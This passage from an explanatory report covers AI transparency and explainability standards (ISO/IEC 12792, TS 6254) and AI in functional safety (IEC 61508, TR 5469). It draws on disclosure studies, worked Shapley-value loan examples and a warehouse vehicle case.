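The taxonomy also differs from a card in that it is a set of entries from which people can make their own forms, rather than a single form to fill in. SC 42 planned for this use. In the 2022 project description, ISO/IEC suggested annexes with a "form" for each group of readers, and named Google's Model Cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes as comparable. The published standard has an informative annex of example templates. A company that already uses model cards can keep them and use the taxonomy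 to identify missing information.

### What developers disclose in practice

Recent studies of disclosure give a fair idea of which elements suppliers tend to omit. However, they cover general AI models and agents, not industrial machines, and they do not measure use of ISO/IEC 12792, which is only a year old.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used 100 yes-or-no indicators to score 13 companies that develop foundation models, the large models on which others build products. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

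The fall is not a like-for-like comparison, because 55 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Some companies did withdraw information, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies scored lowest on what went into their models, such as data and computing power, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. They averaged 17.8 out of 36 on distribution, use and impact. IBM earned every point on inputs, so a commercial developer can disclose this information.

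Safety information is also scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, with 45 fields of information on each. The researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) had no public information. The researchers did not test the agents, so an empty field may mean that a developer did the work but kept it private.

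The largest of the studies, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used an automated tool to turn each model's public documentation into a machine-readable inventory. It covered 97,940 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads. Training datasets appeared in 39% of the inventories, technical limitations in 17%, a safety-risk assessment in 10% and intended use in none.

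That zero is hard to believe. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 Hugging Face model cards listed out-of-scope uses, and a publisher who lists those has usually thought about intended uses too. Erfan and colleagues also warn that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. Their low but non-zero figures are more credible than the zeros, though they may also be underestimates.

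A tool might miss information because publishers use different names for it. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their 100 cards, and usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. A shared vocabulary such as ISO/IEC 12792 could fix this with fairly little effort, since publishers would only have to rename sections they already write.

Developers can also put information in the wrong document. *ES-Trace* (2026) audited 26 code-generating models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. It found no evidence for 55% of the model–aspect pairs when looking only at model cards, and for 34% after following links and references to other documents. None of the 26 cards used the field that Hugging Face provides for carbon emissions, although some of the technical papers reported them. Studies that read only model cards therefore overstate how much developers keep secret, but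 a buyer with little time will probably read only the card too.

### Can a record be complete and still useless?

These studies mostly count whether information is present, and critics of documentation object that this proves little. Erfan and colleagues found that the description field was filled in 99.99% of their inventories, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text. Wan and colleagues admit that earlier editions of their index gave points for useless disclosures, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation".

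Meaningful entries can also fail if they don't contain the information their reader needs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that documentation serves the people who develop models better than those who reuse them. It also cites research that found a gap between providers' performance claims and the results in independent use, so a detailed entry may be wrong for the reader's site.

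Readers may not find the information they need even when it is disclosed. In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) tested the instructions for use that EU law requires for high-risk AI. They surveyed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers. Each participant saw two of 24 questions that a user might have, such as which types of patient were under-represented in the tests. For each question, they chose which of 12 section titles was most likely to cover the answer. The four groups had different priorities, and the results suggested that some of the information was hard to locate. Participants saw only the titles, so users with a search box or an index might find information more easily than the survey suggests.

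Judging a disclosure by the number of completed elements rewards placeholders, and ISO/IEC 12792 cannot prevent that. But that is no reason for suppliers to write less. Safety assessors and accident investigators need the entries on provenance and software versions, even if no worker ever reads them. Wan and colleagues responded to a similar problem by making their indicators stricter, so that a developer now has to list the capabilities for which it specifically optimised the model. A buyer can do the same with the elements in a contract, by asking for "the number of people missed at each light level" rather than accepting "performance information".

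The supplier has to test whether the information is useful to a particular reader. The vehicle's manufacturer could give the worker's card to ten order pickers and ask whether they may crouch in front of a moving vehicle, whom they should call if the aisle is dark, and who can see their picture. If three of them get the same answer wrong, the manufacturer should rewrite that line of the card and test it with ten others. No clause heading in ISO/IEC 12792 mentions such a test, so the manufacturer would have to add it to the procedure, between selecting the elements and publishing them.

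## Choosing an explanation method and checking that it works

A rejected loan applicant may not learn the reason for her score from disclosure alone. ISO/IEC TS 6254, the explainability specification, describes methods for finding and presenting such reasons and gives guidance on which method suits which purpose. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025) lists credit decisions, medical diagnosis and criminal justice among the specification's main uses.

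ISO/IEC sell the full text for 204 Swiss francs, but the definitions, the start of the clause on stakeholders, and a detailed contents list for the rest are free to read. These suggest that a team first decides whose objective the explanation serves, at which stage of the system's life, and what properties the explanation needs, and only then picks a method.

### Whose objective, and at what stage

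ISO/IEC list ten groups of stakeholders, including developers, auditors, regulators, users and the people about whom the system makes decisions. One person can have more than one objective. In one example in TS 6254, a judge has to decide whether to use a bail risk tool, and later wants to know how reliable its score is in a particular case. The judge needs an explanation of how the tool generally works for the first question, and an explanation of the individual score for the second.

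Developers need explanations in terms of the system's components because they can change the system. For loan applicants, who cannot change it, ISO/IEC recommend giving reasons that they can understand and act on. An explanation for end users may even put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is reasonable if it means telling an applicant about her debts rather than her age when both lowered her score, but it does not justify giving her a reason that had no effect on it.

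The definitions in TS 6254 allow such an excuse. An explanation can express either a "rationale", which identifies what affected the decision, or a "justification", which only has to be sufficient for the decision. Suppose a model rejects someone because of her postcode. Her debts would also have been enough for a rejection, but the model didn't use them. "Your debts are too high" is a justification, so it counts as an explanation under TS 6254.

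American lenders are not allowed to use it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the official interpretation of US credit rules requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule is meant partly to discourage discrimination, and a lender allowed to give any sufficient reason could hide the real one. A contract that refers to TS 6254 should therefore specify rationales wherever the reader will treat the explanation as evidence of what happened.

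The life-cycle clause covers the stages from inception to retirement. For development, testing and deployment, it separates work on the explanation component from the use of explanations to improve the system. The warehouse vehicle's engineers, for example, need explanations to find out why the software misses people who crouch, and they also have to test the screen that shows staff why the vehicle stopped. A team that first thinks about explanations at deployment can no longer easily change the type of model.

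### What the explanation has to be like

TS 6254 lists seven properties of an explanation need, including the audience's expertise and the explanation's scope, completeness and depth. Scope is "local" if the explanation covers a single prediction and "global" if it covers how the model makes predictions in general. The detailed guidance on completeness and depth is in the paid text. In ordinary usage, completeness is how many of the reasons the explanation includes, and depth is how much detail it gives about how the system works.

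The document also lists six forms: numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive. A bank could fill in the properties for its loan model like this:

| Reader | Objective | Stage | Scope and completeness | Depth | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Correct a mistake or improve her next application | Operation | Local; main reasons only | Facts she can check | Text |
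| Loan officer | Decide whether to overrule the score | Operation | Local; reasons for and against | Inputs and their effects | Text and a chart |
| Developer | Find the cause of errors | Development and testing | Local and global; as complete as possible | Components of the model | Numbers and interactive tools |
| Auditor | Find out whether the model relies on something it should not | Testing and re-evaluation | Global; every input | Overall effect of each input | Numbers and charts |

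Technical constraints also limit the choice of method. If the bank rents its model from a supplier and can see only the scores, it can change an applicant's data and see how the score changes, but it cannot use a method that needs the model's parameters. The bank should agree with the supplier on what access it will have before signing the contract.

### Four families of methods

ISO/IEC sort the technical approaches into four families: empirical analysis, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, and architecture- and task-driven methods.

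Empirical analysis means running experiments on the system. Ablation, for example, involves removing part of the system or its input and measuring what changes. Suppose the vehicle's engineers suspect that the software recognises people mainly by their legs. They blank out the legs in 6,000 test pictures of standing people, and the number of people missed rises from 3 to 540. When they blank out an equally large patch of torso instead, the number rises only to 60. The second test is necessary because the software was not trained on pictures with blank patches, so any patch might cause errors. The results suggest that the software relies heavily on legs, which would explain its trouble with crouching people.

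Post hoc methods analyse a model after training. A common local method calculates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. To get a global explanation, an analyst can calculate these values for thousands of applicants and average their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs. If income adds 0.10 to half the scores and takes 0.10 from the other half, the average size is 0.10, whereas the plain average is zero and makes income look irrelevant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends global explanations for auditors and local ones for people who decide individual cases.

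An inherently interpretable model needs no separate analysis to explain it, because people can read its decision process in its structure. A leading example is the explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as adding up a separate contribution from each input. A bank could draw one curve that converts income into points and another that converts debt into points. An applicant's points on each curve would explain her score, because the model would add those same points to calculate it.

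Architecture-driven methods build the explanation into how the system does its task. With multi-step processing, for example, the vehicle's software could first mark heads, arms and legs in the image and then use only those marks to decide whether a person is there. An engineer could then see which step failed. Another method trains the system to produce a rationale as an extra output. The team still has to check that the rationale matches the decision process, as it would with a language model's written reasoning.

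### Shapley values for a loan score

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.49. An applicant scores 0.36. The bank compares her with a typical applicant, who scores 0.30. With her income and the typical applicant's debt, the score would be 0.50. With her debt and the typical applicant's income, it would be 0.20.

To calculate the Shapley values, an analyst starts from the typical applicant and swaps in her details one at a time, in every possible order:

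| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 to 0.50: +0.20 | 0.50 to 0.36: −0.14 |
| Debt first | 0.20 to 0.36: +0.16 | 0.30 to 0.20: −0.10 |
| Average | +0.18 | −0.12 |

The two averages add up to 0.06, the difference between 0.30 and 0.36. The order matters because income and debt interact. Alone, her income raises the score by 0.20 and her debt lowers it by 0.10. If these effects added up, the score would be 0.40. The real score is 0.04 lower, and the method subtracts half of this shortfall from each input's effect.

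The values show the applicant that her income helped and her debt hurt, compared with a typical applicant, but not what would happen if she paid off some of the debt. Adding the 0.12 back to her score gives 0.48, which would be a rejection, but with the typical applicant's debt she would actually score 0.50 and get the loan. The values also don't show whether the bank's record of her debt is correct, whether such debts lead to missed payments, or whether the bank's policy is fair.

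A more basic problem with the comparison is that the values explain why she scored 0.06 more than a typical applicant, when she wants to know why she fell 0.13 short of a loan. Suppose the bank compares her instead with someone who only just qualified, at 0.49, whose debt is typical and whose income is slightly lower than hers. With that person's income and her own debt, the score would be 0.35. Her income now contributes +0.01 and her debt −0.14. Changing only the comparison has reduced her income's contribution from the largest to almost nothing.

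Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because a denial notice should show people where they fell short. The official US interpretation gives two example methods, one that compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score and one that compares them with the average of all applicants, so the rules do not settle which reference to use. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley-based procedure for these notices that allows either reference, and illustrated it with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. An applicant compared with such a strong profile may think she needs to improve more than she does.

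Interactions between inputs can also cause the wrong reasons to be ranked first. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives each of the two interacting inputs 2 of the 4 points, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payment and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the credit-use figure is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

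Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Correcting only one would change nothing, so the ranking would give no weight to either, even though together they account for the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues offer no universal rule. A bank could search for the smallest set of corrections that gets the applicant over the pass mark and send her that set alongside the Shapley reasons.

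*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a stronger objection, giving cases in which the only relevant input gets a value of zero. In an invented example, a scorecard gives salaried applicants 1 point whatever their debts, and self-employed applicants 4 points without debt and 0 with it. All four combinations are equally common, and the analyst uses population averages instead of a reference applicant. The average score is 1.5 overall, 1 for salaried applicants, 0.5 for applicants with debt, and 1 for salaried applicants with debt. For a salaried applicant with debt, being salaried contributes −0.5 if it is counted before debt and +0.5 if it is counted after, so its Shapley value is zero. Debt gets −0.5, although it makes no difference to any salaried applicant's score.

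The scorecard is contrived, but its values add up correctly, so a correct total is weak evidence that an explanation is right. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes a similar point about grouped inputs. A bad result for "revolving credit" does not show the applicant whether her balance is too high or her credit limit too low.

### Faithfulness to the model

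An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves. TS 6254 has a related term, "behavioural accuracy", for how well the outcomes derived from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Different tests of faithfulness can give opposite results.

Two of the tests apply to an explanation that names the important inputs. A comprehensiveness test removes the named inputs and checks whether the score changes a lot. A sufficiency test keeps only the named inputs and checks whether the score stays about the same. Suppose a model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, an applicant has both, and the explanation names only one. The explanation passes the sufficiency test because the named problem is enough for the full penalty. It fails the comprehensiveness test because the other problem keeps the penalty in place when the named one is removed.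 If the penalty required both problems, the results would be reversed.

A third test, infidelity, uses the contributions to predict how the score will change and measures the error. In the loan example, the Shapley values predict that replacing the applicant's debt with the typical figure will raise her score by 0.12, but the true rise is 0.14. They also predict that replacing her income will lower it by 0.18, but the true fall is 0.16. These errors come from the interaction between income and debt, so calculating the Shapley values more carefully would not remove them.

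Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed eight such criteria in a common mathematical form. They conclude that the criteria test different claims about the model, so a team has to decide which claim it is making before it can choose a test. That seems right. If the bank tells an applicant "correct this and your score will improve", it needs a test that removes the input, while "this alone was enough to reject you" needs a test that keeps it. The bank should record its choice of test and the reason for it before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to report whichever test its explanations pass.

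Written explanations need an additional check. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a loan refusal letter that a Claude model wrote from Shapley values. The letter says the strongest reason for the refusal was the applicant's 48-month repayment period, compared with an average of about 18 months for approved applicants. It scored 100% for the accuracy of its values, their signs and their ranking. But these scores compare the letter with the Shapley values, so if those values described the model poorly, the letter would repeat the error and still score 100%.

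### Stability

A stable explanation stays much the same when nothing relevant has changed. A team can test this by repeating the calculation for one applicant, changing a technical setting, or retraining the model, then comparing the results. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used retraining to test SHAP, the most common software method for estimating Shapley values. It compared rankings across 100 credit-default models that differed only in their random starting points.

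Data preparation can change the explanations of individual decisions. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands. For between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the test condition, the SHAP value changed substantially although the model's decision did not. The global ranking of inputs barely changed, so a bank that checks only that ranking would miss the problem in the letters it sends to explain individual decisions.

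Patel also tested LIME, another local method. It makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Because the copies are random, the explanation can vary from run to run. In Patel's tests, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs than SHAP.

The two methods can also disagree. In a credit-risk test in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), their top-ten lists of inputs had eight in common, but the input LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Averaging the two rankings would only hide the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends finding out why methods differ, starting by checking whether they explain the same output and treat missing inputs the same way. Both methods can be right if one compares the applicant with a typical person and the other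 with a successful applicant.

Models that make the same prediction can still differ in how SHAP ranks their inputs. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model, four based on decision trees and one linear, on 24 datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 360 models. The study compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, using only cases in which all five kinds made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In 76.8%, the models differed on at least one of their top three inputs.

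For some defendants in a dataset on reoffending, the main reason for a high-risk rating was prior convictions in a tree model but age in a linear model. On census data, sex was among the top three inputs for the linear model but not for the tree model, so an auditor might find a possible bias only in the linear model.

The average combines very different results across datasets. The share of serious disagreements was under 20% for a simple dataset on forged banknotes and over 60% for one with 856 inputs. The study also used different versions of SHAP for the tree and linear models, which may explain some of the disagreement between those models.

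Thackshanaramana ran a stricter comparison on identical data, in which pairs of tree models agreed perfectly and tree and linear models disagreed seriously in 61.9% of cases. The tree models probably agreed because they were nearly identical. They differed only in their random seed, and this type of model makes little or no use of randomness at its default settings. In the main experiment, different kinds of tree model had an average correlation of 0.676.

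The main finding holds despite these objections, but it does not show that any of the explanations was unfaithful. Each could correctly describe its own model, and an applicant is entitled to know why the model that rejected her did so. The disagreement matters when somebody treats an explanation as a fact about the world, such as "age causes reoffending". The March 2025 draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) calls this over-interpretation. Its Annex C lists this concern along with confirmation bias, excessive persuasion, information overload, and security and privacy. The published edition keeps the annex, "Concerns and limitations", as information rather than requirements.

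A bank that trains several models before choosing one can use them to detect fragile explanations. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations between the models' rankings for each person. When the average of four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the study's datasets and have no statistical guarantee, so the bank would need to set its own.

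### Usefulness to people

A faithful and stable explanation can still lead people to make worse decisions. Researchers distinguish over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against measuring only how often people agree with an AI system, because that figure rises whether they accept more correct advice or more wrong advice.

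*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports a test of how accurate but irrelevant details affect people's judgement. The model built for the test predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

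The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. This group's over-reliance rate was also higher, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions. Some participants supplied their own reasons, such as exam grades, which the model did not use. The heading "Abhor a vacuum"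 in Annex C probably refers to this habit of filling gaps.

The experiment is good evidence that explanations can persuade too much and overload readers with information. It is weaker evidence against explanations in general, because the researchers deliberately left out the measures that would have exposed the model. A chart of each input's importance would have put race and gender at the top. The bank should cut from its explanations anything that does not help the reader judge the decision, even if it is true.

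Real explanations can have a similar effect, though. In a user study in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of cases. Adding written explanations and more detailed advice made people more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling when it was wrong. They followed 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8%, and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%.

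Overall, the share of appropriate decisions still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was good. If the same rates held for an AI that was right only half the time, the gain would shrink to less than one percentage point, and if the AI's accuracy were below about 47%, the explanations would reduce the share of appropriate decisions. A bank therefore cannot assume that an explanation screen that worked well in testing will keep working if the model becomes less accurate. The screen may also fail for the minority of applicants about whom the model is often wrong.

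The way an explanation is presented also affects whether people accept wrong answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations were the most likely to persuade people without AI experience to accept a wrong suggestion (73.3%), while bar charts were the most likely to persuade people with experience (59.0%). *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how many of the answers that people judged correct were actually wrong. The share was very high when the explanation gave only points in the answer's favour, and lowest when it gave points for and against. Each version had only 25 participants, so the result needs repeating, but giving both sides is easy to try. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests making users answer a question, such as why the recommendation might be wrong, before they can accept it.

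To test its own screen, the bank could give 60 loan officers 40 old applications with known outcomes, including ten on which the model was wrong. Half the officers would see the explanations and half would see only the score. The bank should count separately how often officers reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It should not rely on asking officers whether they liked the screen, because in the bar exam experiment, satisfaction was highest in the group that the model misled most.

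Confirmation bias is mostly a risk for experts who use explanations to look for faults. An engineer who already blames glare for the vehicle's mistakes can look through heat maps until one highlights a bright patch. Before looking, the engineer should write down what result would count against the theory. The ablation test blanked out the torso to check for such a result, since an equal rise in misses would have shown that the legs mattered no more than the torso.

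Security and privacy limit what an explanation can include. If the bank shows an applicant three similar customers and what happened to their loans, she might recognise a neighbour. If its website shows exactly how much each input contributed to the result for any data people enter, a fraudster can submit invented applications until he knows which figures to fake. The bank can describe groups of customers instead of individuals and give full details only for real applications. It should still let an applicant see the data it holds about her so that she can correct any mistake that led to her being refused the loan.

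### Does explainability cost performance?

Post hoc methods explain a model without changing it, so they do not make it less accurate. Many developers assume that requiring explanations means accepting more mistakes, because they think the most accurate models are too complicated to understand. Post hoc methods do take computing time. An exact Shapley calculation requires a score for every combination of inputs, which is 64 scores for six inputs and more than a million for 20. Faster exact methods exist for tree models, and analysts use estimates for other models.

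The assumption is more plausible for inherently interpretable models, because they are more restricted in how they can combine their inputs. But on tabular data, the loss in performance can be tiny. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with tree models, a neural network and large pre-trained models for tables. It used the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. The interpretable model had an AUC of 0.8430 and took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people. The best of the other models had an AUC of 0.8440 and needed more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

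This was only one medical task, but a broader test gave a similar result. Across the 40 datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had the best average rank of six methods, just ahead of two leading tree methods. On the 24 real-world datasets alone, the best tree method was ahead of the explainable boosting machine by 0.0014.

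The researchers did lose some accuracy when they wanted a model short enough to read quickly. Their own compact models scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points below the leading methods on average. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a test of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods aiming for the sparsest models also take much longer to train. The trade-off is largely between accuracy and brevity. An explainable boosting machine with 80 inputs has 80 curves, and few people could work out a score from them in their heads. TS 6254 calls that ability "simulatability". A loan officer who has to check decisions by hand may need the shorter model even though it makes more mistakes.

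Besides accuracy, another argument for interpretable models is that their explanations are easier to verify. With a post hoc method, the bank has to show that the explanation matches the model, and the tests for this can contradict one another. An interpretable model largely avoids this problem because the explanation is the calculation itself. The bank still has to choose which reasons to put in the letter and check that people understand them. An interpretable model can also be unfair or rely on bad data, but an auditor is more likely to notice signs of this, such as a curve that falls at age 60 for no good reason.

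None of these comparisons covers images, so they are little help to the maker of the warehouse vehicle. A camera image has millions of pixels, and a separate curve for each would be useless because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Multi-step processing is a more realistic option for images, but the manufacturer would have to measure whether it misses more people than a single model does, because no explanation would compensate for any extra injuries.

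For its loan model, the bank can settle the question by training both an interpretable model and an opaque one and comparing them on its own data. It should decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up for interpretability. The cardiovascular study set its margin at 0.005 AUC before comparing the models. If the interpretable model's accuracy is within the bank's margin of the opaque model's, there is little reason to use the opaque one.

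## Deciding whether AI may be used in a safety function

Before the maker of the warehouse vehicle works on explaining its detection software, it has to decide whether software trained on pictures may trigger the stop. Engineers usually settle such questions with IEC 61508, but the current edition dates from 2010 and barely mentions AI. TR 5469 adds a scheme for classifying AI by what it does and how far engineers can check it.

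### How IEC 61508 works

A safety function protects against one specific hazardous event by bringing equipment to a safe state or keeping it there. The vehicle's function is "stop before hitting a person in the path". The basic procedure, which *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) both outline, would run like this for the vehicle:

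1. List the ways it could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse such as a supervisor switching the detection off.
2. Estimate each risk and compare it with what is tolerable.
3. Where a risk is too high and a safer design cannot remove it, define a safety function.
4. Give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much it has to reduce the risk.
5. Build, test and maintain the function with the methods that suit its level.

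IEC 61508 gives example methods for choosing the level but leaves the choice to people who know the industry. It also has two sets of numerical targets. A low-demand function has to act no more than once a year, so its target is the chance that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often, or all the time, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Low demand: chance of failure when needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as an average interval |
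|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which is close to the strict end of the SIL 4 range.

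For a low-demand example, suppose that hydrogen leaks during ship refuelling at a port would produce a flammable cloud once in 10 years, and that one unstopped cloud in 5,000 years is tolerable. The port's automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. The vehicle's stop is a high-demand function because people step into its path every day.

The targets suit random hardware failures, because relays, sensors and other parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure and add up. Systematic failures have a fixed cause, such as a design mistake, and only changing the design, manufacturing or procedures removes them. All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out.

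Testing alone can rarely show that software is good enough. To be 95% confident that a function meets even the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 1, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 34 years of continuous operation for one vehicle. At SIL 3 it would need at least 3,400 years. IEC 61508-3, the part on software, therefore relies mainly on how developers work. It lists techniques for each phase of development and rates how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL, with more rigorous techniques at higher levels.

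A SIL applies to the whole safety function. A supplier's label "SIL 2 camera" can mean at most that the camera is suitable for use in a SIL 2 function. The function could still fail because the vehicle's brakes are too weak.

### Why learned software fits badly

Developers of conventional software break a written requirement into smaller ones and trace each to a piece of code and a test. A draft amendment to the European railway software standard EN 50716, published as iTeh's *Railway Applications*, explains that machine learning software instead learns its behaviour from data, so nobody breaks the requirement into traceable parts. The data probably do not represent every possible input, so it is hard to show how much the tests cover.

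*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* states that a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. For example, the vehicle's trouble with wheelchairs came from the training images rather than a rule somebody wrote, so a reviewer could read every line of code without finding it.

The requirement may also be hard to write. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives an example in an annex that reviews each technique in IEC 61508-3. If the goal is to detect every pedestrian, it is unclear how anyone could define all the possible cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. As a partial answer, the annex cites existing standards for protective sensors. These define person detection in measurable terms that work with any software, such as requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement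 would still not settle which pictures of people to test.

According to the same annex, many techniques, such as error-detecting codes, interface tests and version control, work as usual for AI. Coding rules work for the libraries that run a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, concludes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that developers will have to make up for these limits with other kinds of safety argument.

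Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty comes from open surroundings rather than from AI, because developers of automated vehicles cannot foresee every situation however they write the software. They count the quality of training data and the unreadable model as problems specific to AI. The distinction is also useful in the warehouse, where a hand-written program for recognising people would still meet clothes and postures that its programmers had not thought of. A laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object avoids this problem because it does not need to recognise people.

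In the vehicle's tests, the camera missed 3 of 6,000 standing people, the easiest group to detect. If one person crosses the vehicle's path each hour, that is 0.0005 misses an hour, 50 times the highest failure rate allowed for SIL 1. The comparison is rough because the SIL targets were meant for hardware failures and here every part is working as designed, but a miss endangers the person in the aisle either way.

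### Does any standard forbid AI?

The table of software architecture techniques in IEC 61508-3 has one entry on AI, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, report that the 2010 edition neither recommends this technique nor advises against it at SIL 1. At SIL 2 to 4 it is "not recommended", but a developer can still use it after justifying it and getting the safety assessor's agreement.

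The entry is also narrower than people often assume, since it concerns AI that corrects faults in a system, whereas the vehicle's camera detects people. Engineers who quote it as a general prohibition of AI overstate its scope, but removing it would not help the manufacturer much, because the rest of IEC 61508-3 still assumes traceable requirements. The series is also inconsistent on the subject. As Becker and colleagues point out, Part 7 describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review.

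Machinery standards have the same gap because ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, refers readers to IEC 61508 for most questions about software. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 report on trustworthy AI, covers safety-critical functions only by referring to conventional devices such as light barriers.

TR 5469 states that some International Standards explicitly forbid AI, but it does not name them. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the railway industry does not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. The draft amendment to EN 50716, which went out for comment in April 2026, keeps the existing ratings for AI. Its drafters considered it too early for "less restrictive provisions" because methods of checking AI are immature. They clarified that the table of ratings is for software that runs on the railway and does not directly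 apply to developers' tools.

### The next edition of IEC 61508

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. For both Part 1, which covers the general requirements, and Part 3, the last recorded step is the close of the final vote on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

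The new edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI mostly by referring to other documents. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* describes the draft of Part 1 that went out for comment, whose scope uses the three technology classes from TR 5469. Class I software falls under IEC 61508 alone, while class II software is also subject to the requirements in TS 22440, which ISO/IEC have not yet published. If the new edition comes out first, it will refer developers of class II software to requirements they cannot yet read.

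Class III appears only in a note, which states that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A chip maker could therefore advertise a processor for SIL 3 functions, and a customer could run a class III model on it. The rating would be valid for the processor but would provide no evidence about the model.

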